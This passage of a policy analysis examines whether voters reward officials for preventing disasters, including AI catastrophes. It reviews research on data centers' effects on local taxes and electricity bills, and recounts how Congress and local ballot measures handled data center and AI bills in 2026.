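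The researchers also asked each respondent about an imaginary governor running for reelection. In some versions the governor had raised taxes and cut other programs to pay for more prevention or more relief. In others the governor had avoided the tax increase and cuts by declining to spend more. Spending more on prevention raised the governor's support 3.3 times as much as spending more on relief. The share of respondents who would "definitely" vote for the governor rose by 9.9 percentage points for prevention and by 1.5 points for relief.

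Gilens and colleagues argue that earlier scholars drew the wrong conclusion from election returns. Healy and Malhotra measured how people voted rather than what they thought of preparedness spending. If voters seldom hear about that spending, they won't reward it, however much they like it.

That is a good criticism, and the two sets of results are compatible. Respondents in the experiment were told what the governor had spent. They heard nothing about crime or schools, and no opponent claimed the money had gone to a friend's construction company. Gilens and colleagues acknowledge that their result holds when voters can see prevention and relief equally well, but voters in real elections usually can't.

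To show that the support extends to actual votes, the researchers found 11 state referendums from 1990 to 2022 in which legislatures had asked voters to approve disaster prevention measures. Voters approved nine of them (82 percent), compared with 75 percent of all measures referred by legislatures over a similar period. One more defeat would have put prevention slightly below average. Still, voters did approve substantial spending, including $800 million in Texas for flood mitigation. But in a referendum people vote on the policy itself, so they don't have to find out what an official did or decide whether it should outweigh everything else.

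In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short, one of the researchers, tells officials who assume voters won't reward prevention that "you are wrong." Short adds that a backlash is unlikely if the spending isn't wasteful, the project is bipartisan and officials explain why people need it. The evidence supports the claim about backlash better than the claim that voters reward prevention, since Healy and Malhotra found no significant gain or loss from preparedness. The absence of a penalty may be enough for an official who already wants to vote for AI audits.

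Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so if people supported prevention mainly because of experience, there would be little experience to draw on. Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes?*, asked 2,618 Americans to divide $100 million between disaster preparedness and relief. People who had suffered in a disaster gave no more to preparedness than others did, and neither did people in counties where disasters had caused the most damage or injuries. The most patient respondents, however, gave about $2 million more to preparedness and were more willing to support a local flood-control dam.

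An experiment in the same survey tested whether information changed how people divided the budget. Some respondents read that better preparation could have reduced the cost of Hurricane Katrina from $100 billion to $7 billion. On average, they gave preparedness about $5 million more than people who had read nothing about it, who gave $44 million. Reading about relief made no significant difference. The information about preparedness therefore increased support for it, but only by about a twentieth of the budget, even though it described a 93 percent reduction in the damage from a very well-known hurricane.

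The median survey respondent who had no information about costs or savings gave 48 percent of the money to preparedness. Bechtel and Mannino stress that this is significantly less than half, while Gilens and colleagues point out that it is far more than the government spends. The second comparison is more useful to an official, who has to decide whether to spend more than the government does now.

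Legislators may be part of the problem. For *Legislators do not harness voter support for disaster preparedness*, Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor (2022) surveyed state legislators and the public. The public was equally interested in preparedness and relief, and according to Gilens and colleagues, people on average wanted their states to spend about six times as much on each. But the legislators said they were less responsive to attentive voters' views on preparedness than on relief. According to the 2035 Initiative's policy brief on the study, *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, legislators typically assume that the public cares more about relief.

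The mistaken belief that voters don't care about prevention could sustain itself. A legislator who thinks voters don't care about a levee won't publicize it. Voters who don't hear about the levee can't reward the legislator for it, so the next election seems to confirm the belief. The same could happen with AI, since most voters tell pollsters they want safety standards but rank AI near the bottom of their concerns.

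### Suspicion of officials who prevent too much

Better information might not be enough if voters have good reason to distrust the officials who spend the money. Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, use a mathematical model in which voters don't know politicians' motives. The voters are fully rational and certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters. They still reelect them at very high rates, and would punish an incumbent who spent more.

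This seemingly perverse result can make sense because a big prevention budget might be a sign of corruption. A governor who proposes an expensive flood barrier may want to protect the city or to enrich the company that will build it. The barrier looks the same either way, and years may pass before a storm tests it. If corrupt governors are more likely than honest ones to spend unusually large amounts, a rational voter should treat high spending as a warning sign, even while wishing that honest governors would spend more.

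A similar suspicion arises in AI policy. Critics such as Wimbish and Dayen think big AI companies want a slowdown for financial reasons. A voter who finds that plausible could see a legislator's enthusiasm for strict AI rules as a sign that the legislator is friendly with the companies that would gain from them.

It is less clear that real voters think this way about disasters. Gilens and colleagues asked respondents to rate reasons for preferring relief over prevention, including the worry that officials would misuse prevention money. Respondents rated this worry below several other reasons. The researchers compare prevention with military spending, which Americans support even though it is also hard to monitor, prone to corruption and meant to guard against uncertain threats.

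The comparison is encouraging, but military spending is easier to defend than AI audits because bases and weapons factories employ people in many congressional districts. A member can justify the defense budget by its local benefits without mentioning war.

### Sharks and hurricanes

Voters may also punish officials for things that nobody in government could have prevented. In the summer of 1916, shark attacks terrified the New Jersey shore, and President Woodrow Wilson was up for reelection that November. The political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels argued in a 2002 paper that the beach communities had punished Wilson for the attacks, as Good Authority's *Do shark attacks influence elections?* recounts. They estimated that the attacks lowered Wilson's vote share by more than 3 percentage points in the affected counties, according to Salon (2022). They called this "blind retrospection"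 and said that voters respond to droughts and floods in the same way.

The shark result is disputed. Fowler and Hall, in *Do Shark Attacks Influence Presidential Elections?*, used data on every fatal shark attack in American history and county election returns from 1872 to 2012, and found no systematic evidence that attacks affect elections. They also found that the New Jersey effect shrank when they corrected errors and tried other reasonable methods. Achen and Bartels (2018), in *Statistics as If Politics Mattered*, replied that their critics had ignored the politics of the period and made statistical mistakes. In any case, one election in one state is weak evidence for a theory of democracy, and the evidence on weather is broader. Blattman, a development economist, describes research on India in which voters punished the governing party for bad weather, though fewer did so when the government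 responded vigorously.

Blind punishment would be unfair to officials, but it would still give them some incentive to reduce risks they can affect. Suppose voters always remove whoever is in office when a catastrophe happens. In the example with a 1 percent yearly risk, an official who halves the risk cuts the chance of losing office that way by 2 percentage points a term. That incentive is small, and at Ord's level of risk the reduction is only 0.2 points.

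The main theoretical reply to Achen and Bartels is that rational voters might also vote out more incumbents after a disaster. *Learning about Voter Rationality* (Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg, 2018) argues that a hurricane reveals how well a government prepared. Suppose two-thirds of incumbents are competent but only half of challengers are. Where there is no hurricane, voters learn nothing new and reelect every incumbent, because incumbents are more likely to be competent. Where there is one, voters see how well the incumbent prepared and keep only the competent ones, so the reelection rate is 67 percent instead of 100 percent. A researcher would find that hurricanes hurt incumbents, even though no voter blamed them for the weather.

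If only a third of incumbents are competent, the effect reverses. Voters replace every incumbent when there is no hurricane, but after a hurricane they keep the third who had prepared.

The formal model is a little more general. The result that voters see is

g = (q − d)ᵏ + luck,

where q is the politician's quality, d is the severity of the disaster and k is a positive number. If k is 1, a disaster takes the same amount off the results of good and bad politicians. Voters can simply add it back, so disasters shouldn't affect elections, which is what critics of voters had assumed. If k is less than 1, a disaster widens the gap between them. With a quality of 1.5 for good politicians and 1 for bad ones, and k at one-half, the gap in results grows from 0.22 in calm weather to 0.71 when d is 1. Voters then learn more from a disaster than from a quiet year. If k is more than 1, they learn less.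 Ashworth and colleagues don't claim to know which case is realistic. Their point is that nobody can call voters irrational without first settling this.

The hurricane story reflects well on voters but is discouraging for AI policy, because it depends on disasters that test preparation and leave an electorate able to act on the result. Between disasters, voters have little evidence of how well the government has prepared and may fall back on party loyalty. In Change Research's *When Disaster Strikes, Voters More Confident in Local Community*, 63 percent of Republicans but 11 percent of Democrats were confident in the federal government's disaster preparedness. Confidence varied far less by region, with 31 percent in the West and 36 percent in the Midwest.

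### From floods to an event that has never happened

In 95 percent of Healy and Malhotra's cases, the county had suffered at least one damaging event in the three years before the election. Those voters had frequent chances to see whether preparation worked, and they still didn't reward it. Voters have had no such chance with an AI catastrophe, so the study probably overstates how much they would reward preventing one.

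When disasters recur, the people who advise voters can also learn which defenses work. Suppose each of the 3,141 counties has an independent 1 percent chance of flooding each year, and half of them build a defense that halves the risk. Over four years, about 62 unprotected counties and 31 protected ones would flood. Real floods cluster, which would make the comparison messier, but a statistician could still see within a few years that the defense worked, and a newspaper could report it. A global AI catastrophe would strike protected and unprotected districts together, leaving one observation for the entire world. The $15 return on preparedness comes from thousands of local comparisons, and nobody can calculate a similar figure for AI audits.

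The lack of past losses from AI disasters also makes it harder to build support for AI audits, because advocates can only point to predictions. Anderson and colleagues found that information about losses from earlier disasters can build support for preparedness without difficult predictions about the future. Bechtel and Mannino used Hurricane Katrina as their example of such losses.

Voters may be able to judge an AI law partly by its effect on smaller incidents, such as whether attacks by AI agents on software companies become less frequent after it passes. But a rule that stops agents from breaking into software services might do nothing about engineered viruses. Engineers can use the number of small floods to help estimate the chance of a large one because both come from the same rain and the same river. Nobody has established a similar relationship between small AI incidents and catastrophic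 ones.

People can value prevention without having suffered the disaster. Of these findings, this one applies best to AI. It held in two separate surveys and fits the wide support for AI safety standards in polls. The candidate experiment applies less well. Its respondents already knew that floods and epidemics happen and only had to decide whether to prepare for them, whereas many voters doubt that an AI catastrophe will happen at all.

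Pandemics are closer to the AI case than floods are, because a severe one comes perhaps once in a century. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, Malhotra wrote in Good Authority that the incentives found in the 2009 study were partly to blame for the country's poor preparation. Covid later changed some minds. In the 2021 survey by Gilens and colleagues, even most Trump voters said the government should have spent more to prepare for such a pandemic. By 2023, however, support for more spending on disaster prevention had fallen by 6.6 points on a 100-point scale, about twice as much as support for relief had.

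Attention faded much faster in New Orleans. In late 2006, the year after Katrina, 30 percent of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 percent of the city's voters named flood protection as the top concern. The questions weren't identical, which probably exaggerates the drop. Hurricane Betsy in 1965 had led the federal government to begin a large levee project in the city, but the completion date slipped from 1978 to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was unfinished when Katrina hit.

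Disasters can also create a lasting demand for the wrong kind of prevention. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the government invested heavily in airport security, which every passenger can see. Healy and Malhotra suggest that it may have overinvested, because voters reward what they notice. A serious AI disaster might have the same effect. It would give officials a strong electoral reason to prevent another, but the safest way to win votes would be to take visible precautions against the same kind of disaster.

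## What data centers bring and cost the people who live near them

Data centers are the part of the AI industry that constituents can see most easily, which makes them a favorable case for judging policy by its visible effects. A campus can cover hundreds of acres and hum all night, and power bills have risen in much of the country while companies were building data centers. Residents are good judges of the noise and the lost farmland, but they are much less able to judge how a data center affects their power bills, which matters to far more people.

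### What Loudoun County collects

Loudoun County, Virginia, outside Washington, has the world's largest concentration of data centers. It taxes the land and buildings like other real estate, but it taxes the computers inside at a much higher rate, as business equipment. In 2024 that rate was $4.15 per $100 of assessed value. The county assesses new computers at 50 percent of what they cost, then at 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent as they age. A company that installs $500 million of servers therefore owes, over five years,

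$500 million × (0.5 + 0.4 + 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.1) × 4.15% ≈ $31 million.

Sixty percent of that comes in the first two years, so the county's income depends on companies continuing to replace their equipment.

*Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), by the state legislature's research arm, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), put data centers' share of Loudoun County's revenue at 31 percent. The county cut its real estate tax rate from $1.085 per $100 in 2018 to $0.805 in 2025, a difference of $1,960 a year on a $700,000 house. But house prices also rose over those years, which lets a county collect the same money at a lower rate, so homeowners can't tell from their tax bills how much of the cut came from data centers.

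The state pays for part of this. Virginia charges no sales tax on equipment for data centers that invest at least $150 million and create 50 well-paid jobs, or fewer in poorer areas. At Northern Virginia's 6 percent rate, the exemption on $500 million of servers is worth $30 million. Only about $5 million of that would have been local sales tax, so Loudoun gains far more than it loses. Most of the rest would have gone to the state. JLARC estimated in 2019 that 90 percent of the investment wouldn't have come without the exemption. If so, Virginia gave up little, because it couldn't have taxed servers that companies had installed in another state. The case for the exemption depends on that estimate, which residents can't check from what they see locally.

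Construction brings far more jobs than operation does. JLARC found that building a typical data center employs about 1,500 workers on site at its peak, while a finished 250,000-square-foot building employs only about 50 full-time workers, roughly half of them contractors. T&D World's *Data Centers and Utilities* cites much larger figures from Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a federal research center, which credits well-managed data center investments with 3,000 to 5,000 jobs and more than $100 million a year in tax revenue. Both sets of figures can be right only if Oak Ridge's cover much bigger projects or include construction and jobs at other businesses. *Voters want relief from rising power bills* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the building-trades unions see data centers as a jobs bonanza. That makes sense for electricians who can move from one site to the next, but a town that gets a single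 building will see the crews leave after a year or two.

JLARC also found that most Virginia data centers used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. Their constant noise was generally too quiet to damage hearing, but some neighbors said it harmed their well-being, and about a third of the state's data centers stood near homes. The visible-effects test works well for nuisances like these, because affected residents know more about them than officials do. In March 2025 Loudoun's supervisors ended automatic approval for data centers in the areas that still had it, so they must now approve each new proposal.

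### How a data center reaches a power bill

A new data center can lower its neighbors' bills. Suppose a utility sells 9 billion kilowatt-hours a year and has $540 million a year in fixed costs, such as poles, wires and substations, which it must pay however much power it sells. If every customer pays the same share per kilowatt-hour, that comes to 6 cents. A data center then arrives and buys another 1 billion kilowatt-hours, which means drawing about 115 megawatts around the clock. If the grid has room for it, the cost per kilowatt-hour becomes

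$540 million ÷ 10 billion = 5.4 cents,

and a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month saves $5.40.

The grid may not have room, however. If new substations and lines add $100 million a year, the cost rises to 6.4 cents and the household pays $3.60 a month more than it did originally. If they add less than $60 million a year, everyone else's rates fall even though they are helping to pay for the new equipment. In the worst case, the data center closes while the utility is still paying off the equipment. The original customers then have to cover $640 million, or 7.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the household pays $10 a month more than if the data center had never come.

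Regulators divide a utility's costs among groups such as households and factories, often according to how much electricity each group uses when total demand is highest. Fortune (2026) describes this rule as a potential loophole. A data center that cuts back for a few hours on the hottest afternoons can shrink its share of the year's costs. Some of that discount is fair, since the cutback also reduces strain on the grid, but the utility may still have to build a line big enough for the data center's full load. A University of Florida article points out that data centers have advocates when regulators divide these costs, while households may have none. *Extracting Profits from the Public* (Martin and Peskoe, 2025) describes how utilities that compete for big technology customers can offer them discounts and recover the money from other customers.

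Bills also rise when power itself gets more expensive. Grid operators call on the cheapest plants first, and the last plant they need sets the price for all of them, so extra demand raises the cost of the power households already buy. PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, also pays plants to be available at peak times, at a capacity price set by auction. For the year beginning in June 2025, that price jumped from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. For a household that draws 2.5 kilowatts at the peak, the cost of capacity rose from roughly $2 to $20 a month. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) calls data centers the dominant driver of that jump, though plant retirements and changes to PJM's rules also contributed. Existing plants receive the higher price as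 well as new ones, so households can pay much more before any new plants are built.

### From a small saving to $15 a month

In *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026) estimate that data centers lowered residential electricity rates in the 48 contiguous states between 2015 and 2024. Two of the three work at EPRI, a research institute that electric utilities fund.

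Comparing states by their number of data centers could mislead, because companies may build where they expect power to stay cheap. Watten and colleagues therefore compared states by the length of interstate highway that a 1947 federal plan gave them. Data centers follow fiber-optic cables, which tend to follow those highways, but the plan shouldn't otherwise affect today's power prices after accounting for population and economic output. States with more planned highway got more data centers and had lower electricity rates than similar states in their region.

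The method relies on highway mileage from 1947, which never changes, so it can't show what happened within a state as data centers arrived. It may also pick up other differences between states, since those with long highways tend to be large and may have cheaper land for power plants. When Watten and colleagues compared states with themselves over time, the effect shrank almost to nothing. The headline figure, a 6 percent fall in rates from 2019 to 2024, uses the estimate for the whole decade. Their separate estimate for those years would give a fall of about 3 percent. The study is good evidence against a large national increase in rates before 2025, but weaker evidence that rates fell.

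In *Who Pays for Growth?*, Meeks, Pless and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They linked the arrival of data centers between 2010 and 2024 to individual utilities' prices and investments, and found that residential rates rose by 2.1 percent. The increase was smaller where utilities made better use of their existing equipment, as expected from the fixed-cost arithmetic.

Vishrut Rana, Christian Kaps and Serguei Netessine, of Harvard and the University of Pennsylvania, studied 385 data centers and 42 utilities. They attribute to data centers only about 4 percent of the rise in residential power prices from 2020 to 2025 (Nordqvist, *Data centers had different effects on industrial and household power prices*, 2026). Angela Ryu and Shon Hiatt of the University of Southern California found an even smaller effect (Bot Mutiny, *Cornell Study*, 2026).

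The table converts these results into changes to a $150 monthly bill for 900 kilowatt-hours. It also includes a forecast by Zhou and colleagues of what would happen in Texas if companies built all 371 data centers they had announced for 2030.

| Study | What it measures | Change in the monthly bill |
|---|---|---|
| Watten and colleagues | Growth of data centers in 48 states, 2019–2024 | $4 to $9 lower |
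| Ryu and Hiatt, in Bot Mutiny | Doubling of one utility's data center capacity | About $0.90 higher |
| Rana, Kaps and Netessine, in Nordqvist | Data centers added at 42 utilities, 2020–2025 | About $1.50 higher |
| Meeks and colleagues | Arrival of data centers, 2010–2024 | About $3 higher |
| Zhou and colleagues | All announced Texas projects, summer half of the year | About $15 higher |

### Why the studies disagree

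The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Latitude Media notes that Watten and colleagues' data stop at the end of 2024, when the grid still had spare capacity and gas was cheap. The jump in PJM's capacity price came the next year. An earlier study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle also stops in 2024. According to Marginal Revolution's *Are new data centers boosting electricity prices?* (2025), it found lower prices in states where demand had grown most between 2019 and 2024. Even then, PJM's region was an exception, according to E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026).

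Researchers also measure different prices. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, estimate that existing data centers have raised wholesale prices by 2 to 6 percent nationwide, and by much more near the main clusters. If wholesale power makes up half of a household's bill and the supplier passes on the whole increase, the bill rises by 1 to 3 percent, which is close to what Meeks and colleagues found. Gioino cites a Bloomberg analysis in which wholesale prices near some data centers rose as much as 267 percent in five years. That figure is for the most extreme places, and wholesale power is only part of a household's bill. The period also began around the pandemic, when power was unusually cheap.

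A widely quoted Cornell University estimate, by Cheng Feng and Fengqi You, puts the grid costs of data center growth at $8.25 billion for 2025, according to Bot Mutiny. They estimate that data centers covered 38 percent of this and residents paid most of the rest. Fengqi You blames rules that divide costs by past consumption, since a data center that hasn't been built yet has none. In a similar calculation, *Finally, Something Everyone Agrees On* (Jacobs, 2025) found that utilities in seven PJM states had passed at least $4.3 billion in such costs to consumers in 2024.

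These are strong grounds for calling the arrangement unfair, but they don't show that households paid more overall. Suppose the new equipment in the invented utility had cost $50 million a year. The data center would have paid only a tenth of that, but other customers' rates would still have fallen because it would also have paid a tenth of the cost of the old grid. One has to count both payments to know whether households lost.

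Some of the disagreements are harder to explain. Meeks and colleagues find the largest increases at investor-owned utilities, the private companies that serve most Americans, while Ryu and Hiatt find a significant effect only at cooperatives and city-owned utilities. Feng and You estimate that data centers raised wholesale prices by almost 20 percent in the southern Bay Area, but Kay and colleagues find little effect in most of California. Differences in method probably account for some of this, but nobody has shown which differences matter.

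Through 2024, the average effect on households nationally was probably small and could have been in either direction, but the outlook is worse. PJM expects consumers' electricity costs to rise by $6.3 billion over three years, mostly because of data centers, according to another article in Fortune (2026). That is about $94 per person if shared equally among the roughly 67 million people PJM serves. The Texas forecast is higher partly because it assumes that companies will build everything they have announced, which is unlikely. But building less may not reduce the increase proportionally. With only a quarter of the announced load, the wholesale part of the increase would still be 60 percent as large.

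### A bill is easy to see, but its cause isn't

Power bills were rising for other reasons too. Donohoo-Vallett, King and colleagues list volatile gas prices, spending on wires, inflation, storm repairs and wildfire prevention. How much each contributes varies by region and even by utility. If a family's bill is higher six months after a data center opens nearby, the data center may not be the cause.

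The way regulators set rates makes this worse. They usually set residential rates for a utility's whole territory, as the New Jersey State Policy Lab (2026) explains, so a town with a data center pays the same rates as a town 50 miles away without one. Residents can't learn much by comparing the two. The lab looked for large local increases in New Jersey and found evidence that was "weak, mixed, and small in magnitude." In a later article for the lab, *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?*, Tuvel (2026) answers "mostly not yet."

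Data centers in one state can also raise bills in another. Bot Mutiny notes Feng and You's finding that households in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Ohio bear part of the cost of expanding the grid for Virginia's data centers. A New Jersey mayor who keeps a promise to block a data center because bills are rising might therefore find that voters' bills go on rising. If the company builds in the next county instead, on the same grid, it puts about the same pressure on wholesale prices, and the mayor's town loses the tax revenue.

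In the Texas model, 68 percent of the increase in electricity prices comes from wholesale prices and 32 percent from charges for transmission lines. Making data centers pay for their own grid upgrades, a popular remedy, would address only the smaller part, and the bill before Congress would only require state regulators to consider such a rule. Letting companies build gas plants beside their data centers would cut the increase from 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to 0.92 cents, but people nearby would then live near a gas plant as well as a data center.

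Officials who use the visible-effects test still have to rely on experts. A constituent can report that the bill went up by $20, but only an economist can estimate how much of that a given policy caused, and economists currently disagree about whether the average effect nationwide is above or below zero. This weakens one of the main arguments for the test, that voters can check the results for themselves. Effects on power bills are still easier to study than catastrophic risk, because researchers have many years of prices from thousands of utilities, and another five years of data should settle much of the dispute. In the meantime, officials can ask useful questions. Nordqvist suggests asking how much power a project expects to use, when, and who pays if it uses less.

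### Winners and losers in the same town

Even a correct average would hide who gains and who loses. A farmer who sells land to a developer may become rich, while the family across the road has to live with the noise. In Loudoun, a lower property tax rate is worth twice as much to the owner of a $700,000 house as to the owner of a $350,000 one, and a renter gains only if the landlord passes the saving on. Higher electricity rates are harder on poorer households, which spend a larger share of their income on power. CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* (2026) reports that lower-income rural households bore a disproportionate share of the costs in the Cornell study.

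Data centers can also hurt other employers. Rana, Kaps and Netessine found that data centers raised industrial electricity prices by $5.40 per megawatt-hour, about three times the increase for households. A factory that uses 50,000 megawatt-hours a year would pay $270,000 more, which might cover the wages of several workers. If the factory laid those workers off, they might never connect the loss of their jobs with the data center.

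The same residents also benefit from AI itself. A nurse may finish paperwork sooner, and a parent may get sensible advice at midnight about a child's fever. But these services work equally well in a county that rejected every data center, so residents have no reason to thank the county board for them. They blame the board for the noise and perhaps give it some credit for the tax revenue. A local official who judged AI only by that credit and blame would leave out most of what AI does for residents.

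## How voters and lawmakers treated AI in 2026

Data centers became a national campaign issue in the same months that prominent AI researchers were warning of human extinction. Congress could have acted on either subject before the November election, when voters could respond to what it did. The year provides the best evidence so far of how electoral pressure affects AI policy. But Republicans had a very bad year in general, so it is hard to tell how many votes had anything to do with AI.

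### One weekend in September

After Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress declined to organize one. Saunders (2026), in *AIPolitics 29*, collects their answers from one weekend. David Sacks, who built the administration's hands-off approach to AI, told Amodei to go ahead without waiting for permission. President Trump blamed the warnings on negative forces and said whoever wins AI wins. Kevin Hassett, a White House economic adviser, said the administration was studying a kill switch but would like the private sector to run any slowdown. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, opposed a moratorium, warned about China and said the companies were responsible for making AI safe.

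Sacks's answer overlooks that a company may lose its customers to rivals if it slows down alone, and that companies could break antitrust law if they slow down together. Saunders notes that Congress had already written the kind of antitrust bill the companies wanted.

Republicans weren't united. Utah Governor Spencer Cox also ruled out a moratorium but said the federal government needed to play "a much bigger role." Some House Democrats asked Johnson to delay the coming recess until lawmakers passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* (2026).

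For two months, House Speaker Johnson's leadership team was noncommittal about the Ratepayer Protection Act, the bill on who pays for data centers' grid upgrades. It then scheduled a vote shortly before the House left to campaign. *House overwhelmingly passes bill to shield ratepayers from data centers* (Portuondo and Davidson, 2026) reports that Republicans in close races had pushed their leaders to take up the bill, and that many had recently signed on as sponsors. This is fairly direct evidence of electoral pressure, since these members had the most to fear from voters.

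### What it means to "consider" a standard

The act, H.R. 9340, adds a standard requiring data centers of 100 megawatts or more to pay for their grid upgrades to a list in the Public Utility Regulatory Policies Act of 1978. State regulators must hold a proceeding and reach a decision on each standard on the list, but they can reject it.

The Constitution helps explain this roundabout method. States regulate the rates that households pay, and Congress can't order state officials to carry out a federal program. In *FERC v. Mississippi* (1982), the Supreme Court narrowly upheld the 1978 law, partly because it only required states to consider the federal standards. Congress could instead put the duty on the companies. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, the senior Democrat on the energy committee, had a bill that would do so.

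A duty to consider a standard still has some value because, as Saunders points out, a proceeding forces a regulator to give a written answer by a deadline and gives customers a place to challenge the utility's figures. But the U.S. House text exempts any utility in a state that has already held a proceeding on a comparable standard, or whose legislature has voted on one, even if the state rejected the standard. Many of the states with the most data centers have probably held such proceedings, so the bill would have the least effect where the problem is most advanced.

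The bill was popular partly because it was weak. The House Committee on Energy and Commerce approved it 52 to 0 on July 21. As introduced, it covered any customer with a large enough electricity demand, including steel mills. The committee narrowed it to computing facilities, and the steel industry's trade group dropped its objections, according to Roll Call's *Bill aimed at voter anger over data centers passes House* (2026). Technology companies also had little reason to oppose the bill, since it would write into law parts of a voluntary White House pledge that more than 300 utilities, data center companies and others had already signed.

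### 417 to 3, and then no law

The House passed the bill 417 to 3 on September 16. All three opponents were progressive Democrats. Frank Pallone of New Jersey, the senior Democrat on the committee, voted for it but called it "imperfect."

The bill reached the Senate the next day. Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican in a close race for reelection, asked for unanimous consent to pass it, which any senator can block. Heinrich objected because the standard was voluntary, and asked for consent to pass the mandatory version instead. Ohio's other senator, Republican Bernie Moreno, objected to that request, according to Roll Call's *Ratepayer bill aimed at data center buildout blocked in Senate* (2026).

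On September 30 the Republican leadership tried again with a vote to begin debate, which needs 60 senators. It got 57, including four Democrats. In Roll Call's *Voluntary ratepayer protection bill blocked in Senate again* (2026), the Republican leader, John Thune, accuses Democrats of wanting to deny his party a win in an election year. Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, calls the bill "toothless" and demands that data centers pay "by law, not by suggestion or hope or whim."

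Both explanations are probably right. Punchbowl News, which Goddard (2026) quotes in *Senate Democrats Block Data Center Bill*, described the Democrats as choosing between looking bad for blocking a bill that nearly all their House colleagues had supported and giving Husted a victory on the defining issue of the Ohio race. They also had a respectable reason to object, because a weak law can relieve the pressure for a strong one. But electoral pressure alone would have pushed them both to support the bill, because they couldn't ignore the subject, and to block it, because they didn't want to share the credit.

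When the bill stalled, households lost very little before the election and perhaps not much afterward. If President Trump had signed it on October 1, 2026, regulators would have had until October 2027 to open a proceeding and until October 2028 to reach a decision. Any effect on power bills would have come after that. The consulting firm ClearView Energy Partners expected the bill to "largely reinforce" a change that states were already making, according to *House passes ratepayer protection bill to limit data center cost shifts* (Howland, 2026).

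The bill therefore does badly on a strict version of the visible-effects test, because constituents would have noticed no change before the next election, or possibly the one after. They could notice the vote, though. David Mayhew argued in *Congress: The Electoral Connection* (1974) that members of Congress often win support by taking positions voters like, whether or not anything comes of them. Electricity bills are a good subject for this because every voter gets one. In September 2026, the pressure to do something visible produced legislation on a subject voters notice, which is much easier than producing results they notice.

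### What happened to the frontier safety bills

By mid-September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of bills to regulate AI or help it grow, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development* (Bullis, 2026). In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found lawmakers more willing than before to regulate how companies develop AI, but saw no quick way to pass a law. Two weeks later, *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026) said the only action Congress could plausibly take before the election was a "relatively toothless" one on electricity costs. Congress went home without passing the FRONTIER Act or any other law on catastrophic risk. In December, Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, still described a federal standard as something the new Congress might bring.

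President Trump's position makes it hard to tell whether legislators facing voters chose lower electricity bills over preventing catastrophe. He opposed most AI regulation, so a safety bill would have needed many Republicans to defy their own president weeks before an election. By contrast, Portuondo and Davidson report that the chairman of the House committee presented the ratepayer bill to colleagues as consistent with White House aims.

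The two kinds of bill also differ in that the FRONTIER Act would place binding duties on some of the richest companies in the world, while the ratepayer bill calls for regulators to hold a hearing. Heinrich's proposal is a better match for the FRONTIER Act because it would also bind companies. It failed too, blocked by a single objection in the Senate, even though it dealt with power costs, the most visible AI issue in the country. The voluntary ratepayer bill on the same issue got 417 votes in the House. Visibility got the issue onto the floor, but it wasn't enough to pass a binding law.

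### Forty local victories

Voters decided some questions directly on November 3. In October, *Voters will decide on 41 data center ballot measures amid rising backlash* (Merino, 2026) counted 41 local data center measures in eight states, most of them proposing bans, moratoriums or tighter zoning. By August, Ballotpedia, which tracks American elections, had found only about eight on the year's local ballots.

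Opponents of data centers won 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to a November 6 count by Ballotpedia cited in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). This is the best figure because it came later than the others and from an organization that tracks ballot measures. Merino (2026), in *Anti-data center ballot measures on track to go 40-1*, gave the same result the day after the election, while the libertarian magazine Reason reported that opponents won all but two. One of the 41 measures, in Emporia, Kansas, was about battery storage, and without it the record appears to be 39 of 40. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, counts ten states instead of eight, perhaps because of different rules about what to include.

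These differences matter little because the result is lopsided on any count. But the towns that voted aren't a random sample. A question reaches the ballot only if somebody gathers signatures or persuades a council, which mostly happens where a developer has proposed something and residents are already angry. The results show that organized opponents usually win, but not that 40 out of 41 American towns would ban data centers.

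The measures are also the clearest case of the visible-effects test working as its supporters say it should. Residents voted only on the effects they expected a data center to have on their town. A town can't use the same method on frontier AI, because keeping out a data center doesn't protect residents from a model trained elsewhere. A Maine town's 180-day moratorium may be sensible land-use policy, but it has almost no effect on the chance of a catastrophe.

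Statewide measures would have more force. A group called Conserve Ohio filed one in March 2026 to ban data centers that draw more than 25 megawatts, but in June it postponed its campaign to the 2027 ballot.

### A major factor for half, the top issue for 3 percent

CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls showing that data centers were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most important issue. Large majorities opposed having one in their community, nationally and in every state with a close Senate race. But Reason reports that in an NBC News poll just before the election, only 3 percent called data centers the most important issue facing the country.

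Both can be true, because an exit poll lets a voter call any number of issues major factors, and someone who is angry about prices, corruption and the president may add data centers to the list. Reason also observes that voters' main worry about data centers is the cost of electricity, and that the cost of living was the most commonly named concern in the NBC poll. Some of the people who named it may have had data centers in mind.

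The 3 percent helps set a rough limit on one kind of effect. If those voters would otherwise have split evenly between the parties, but all voted Democratic because of data centers, the Democrats' margin would have grown by 3 points. That is enough to decide a close Senate race, but a sweep of both chambers needed much more. Any larger effect must have come from people who cared more about something else.

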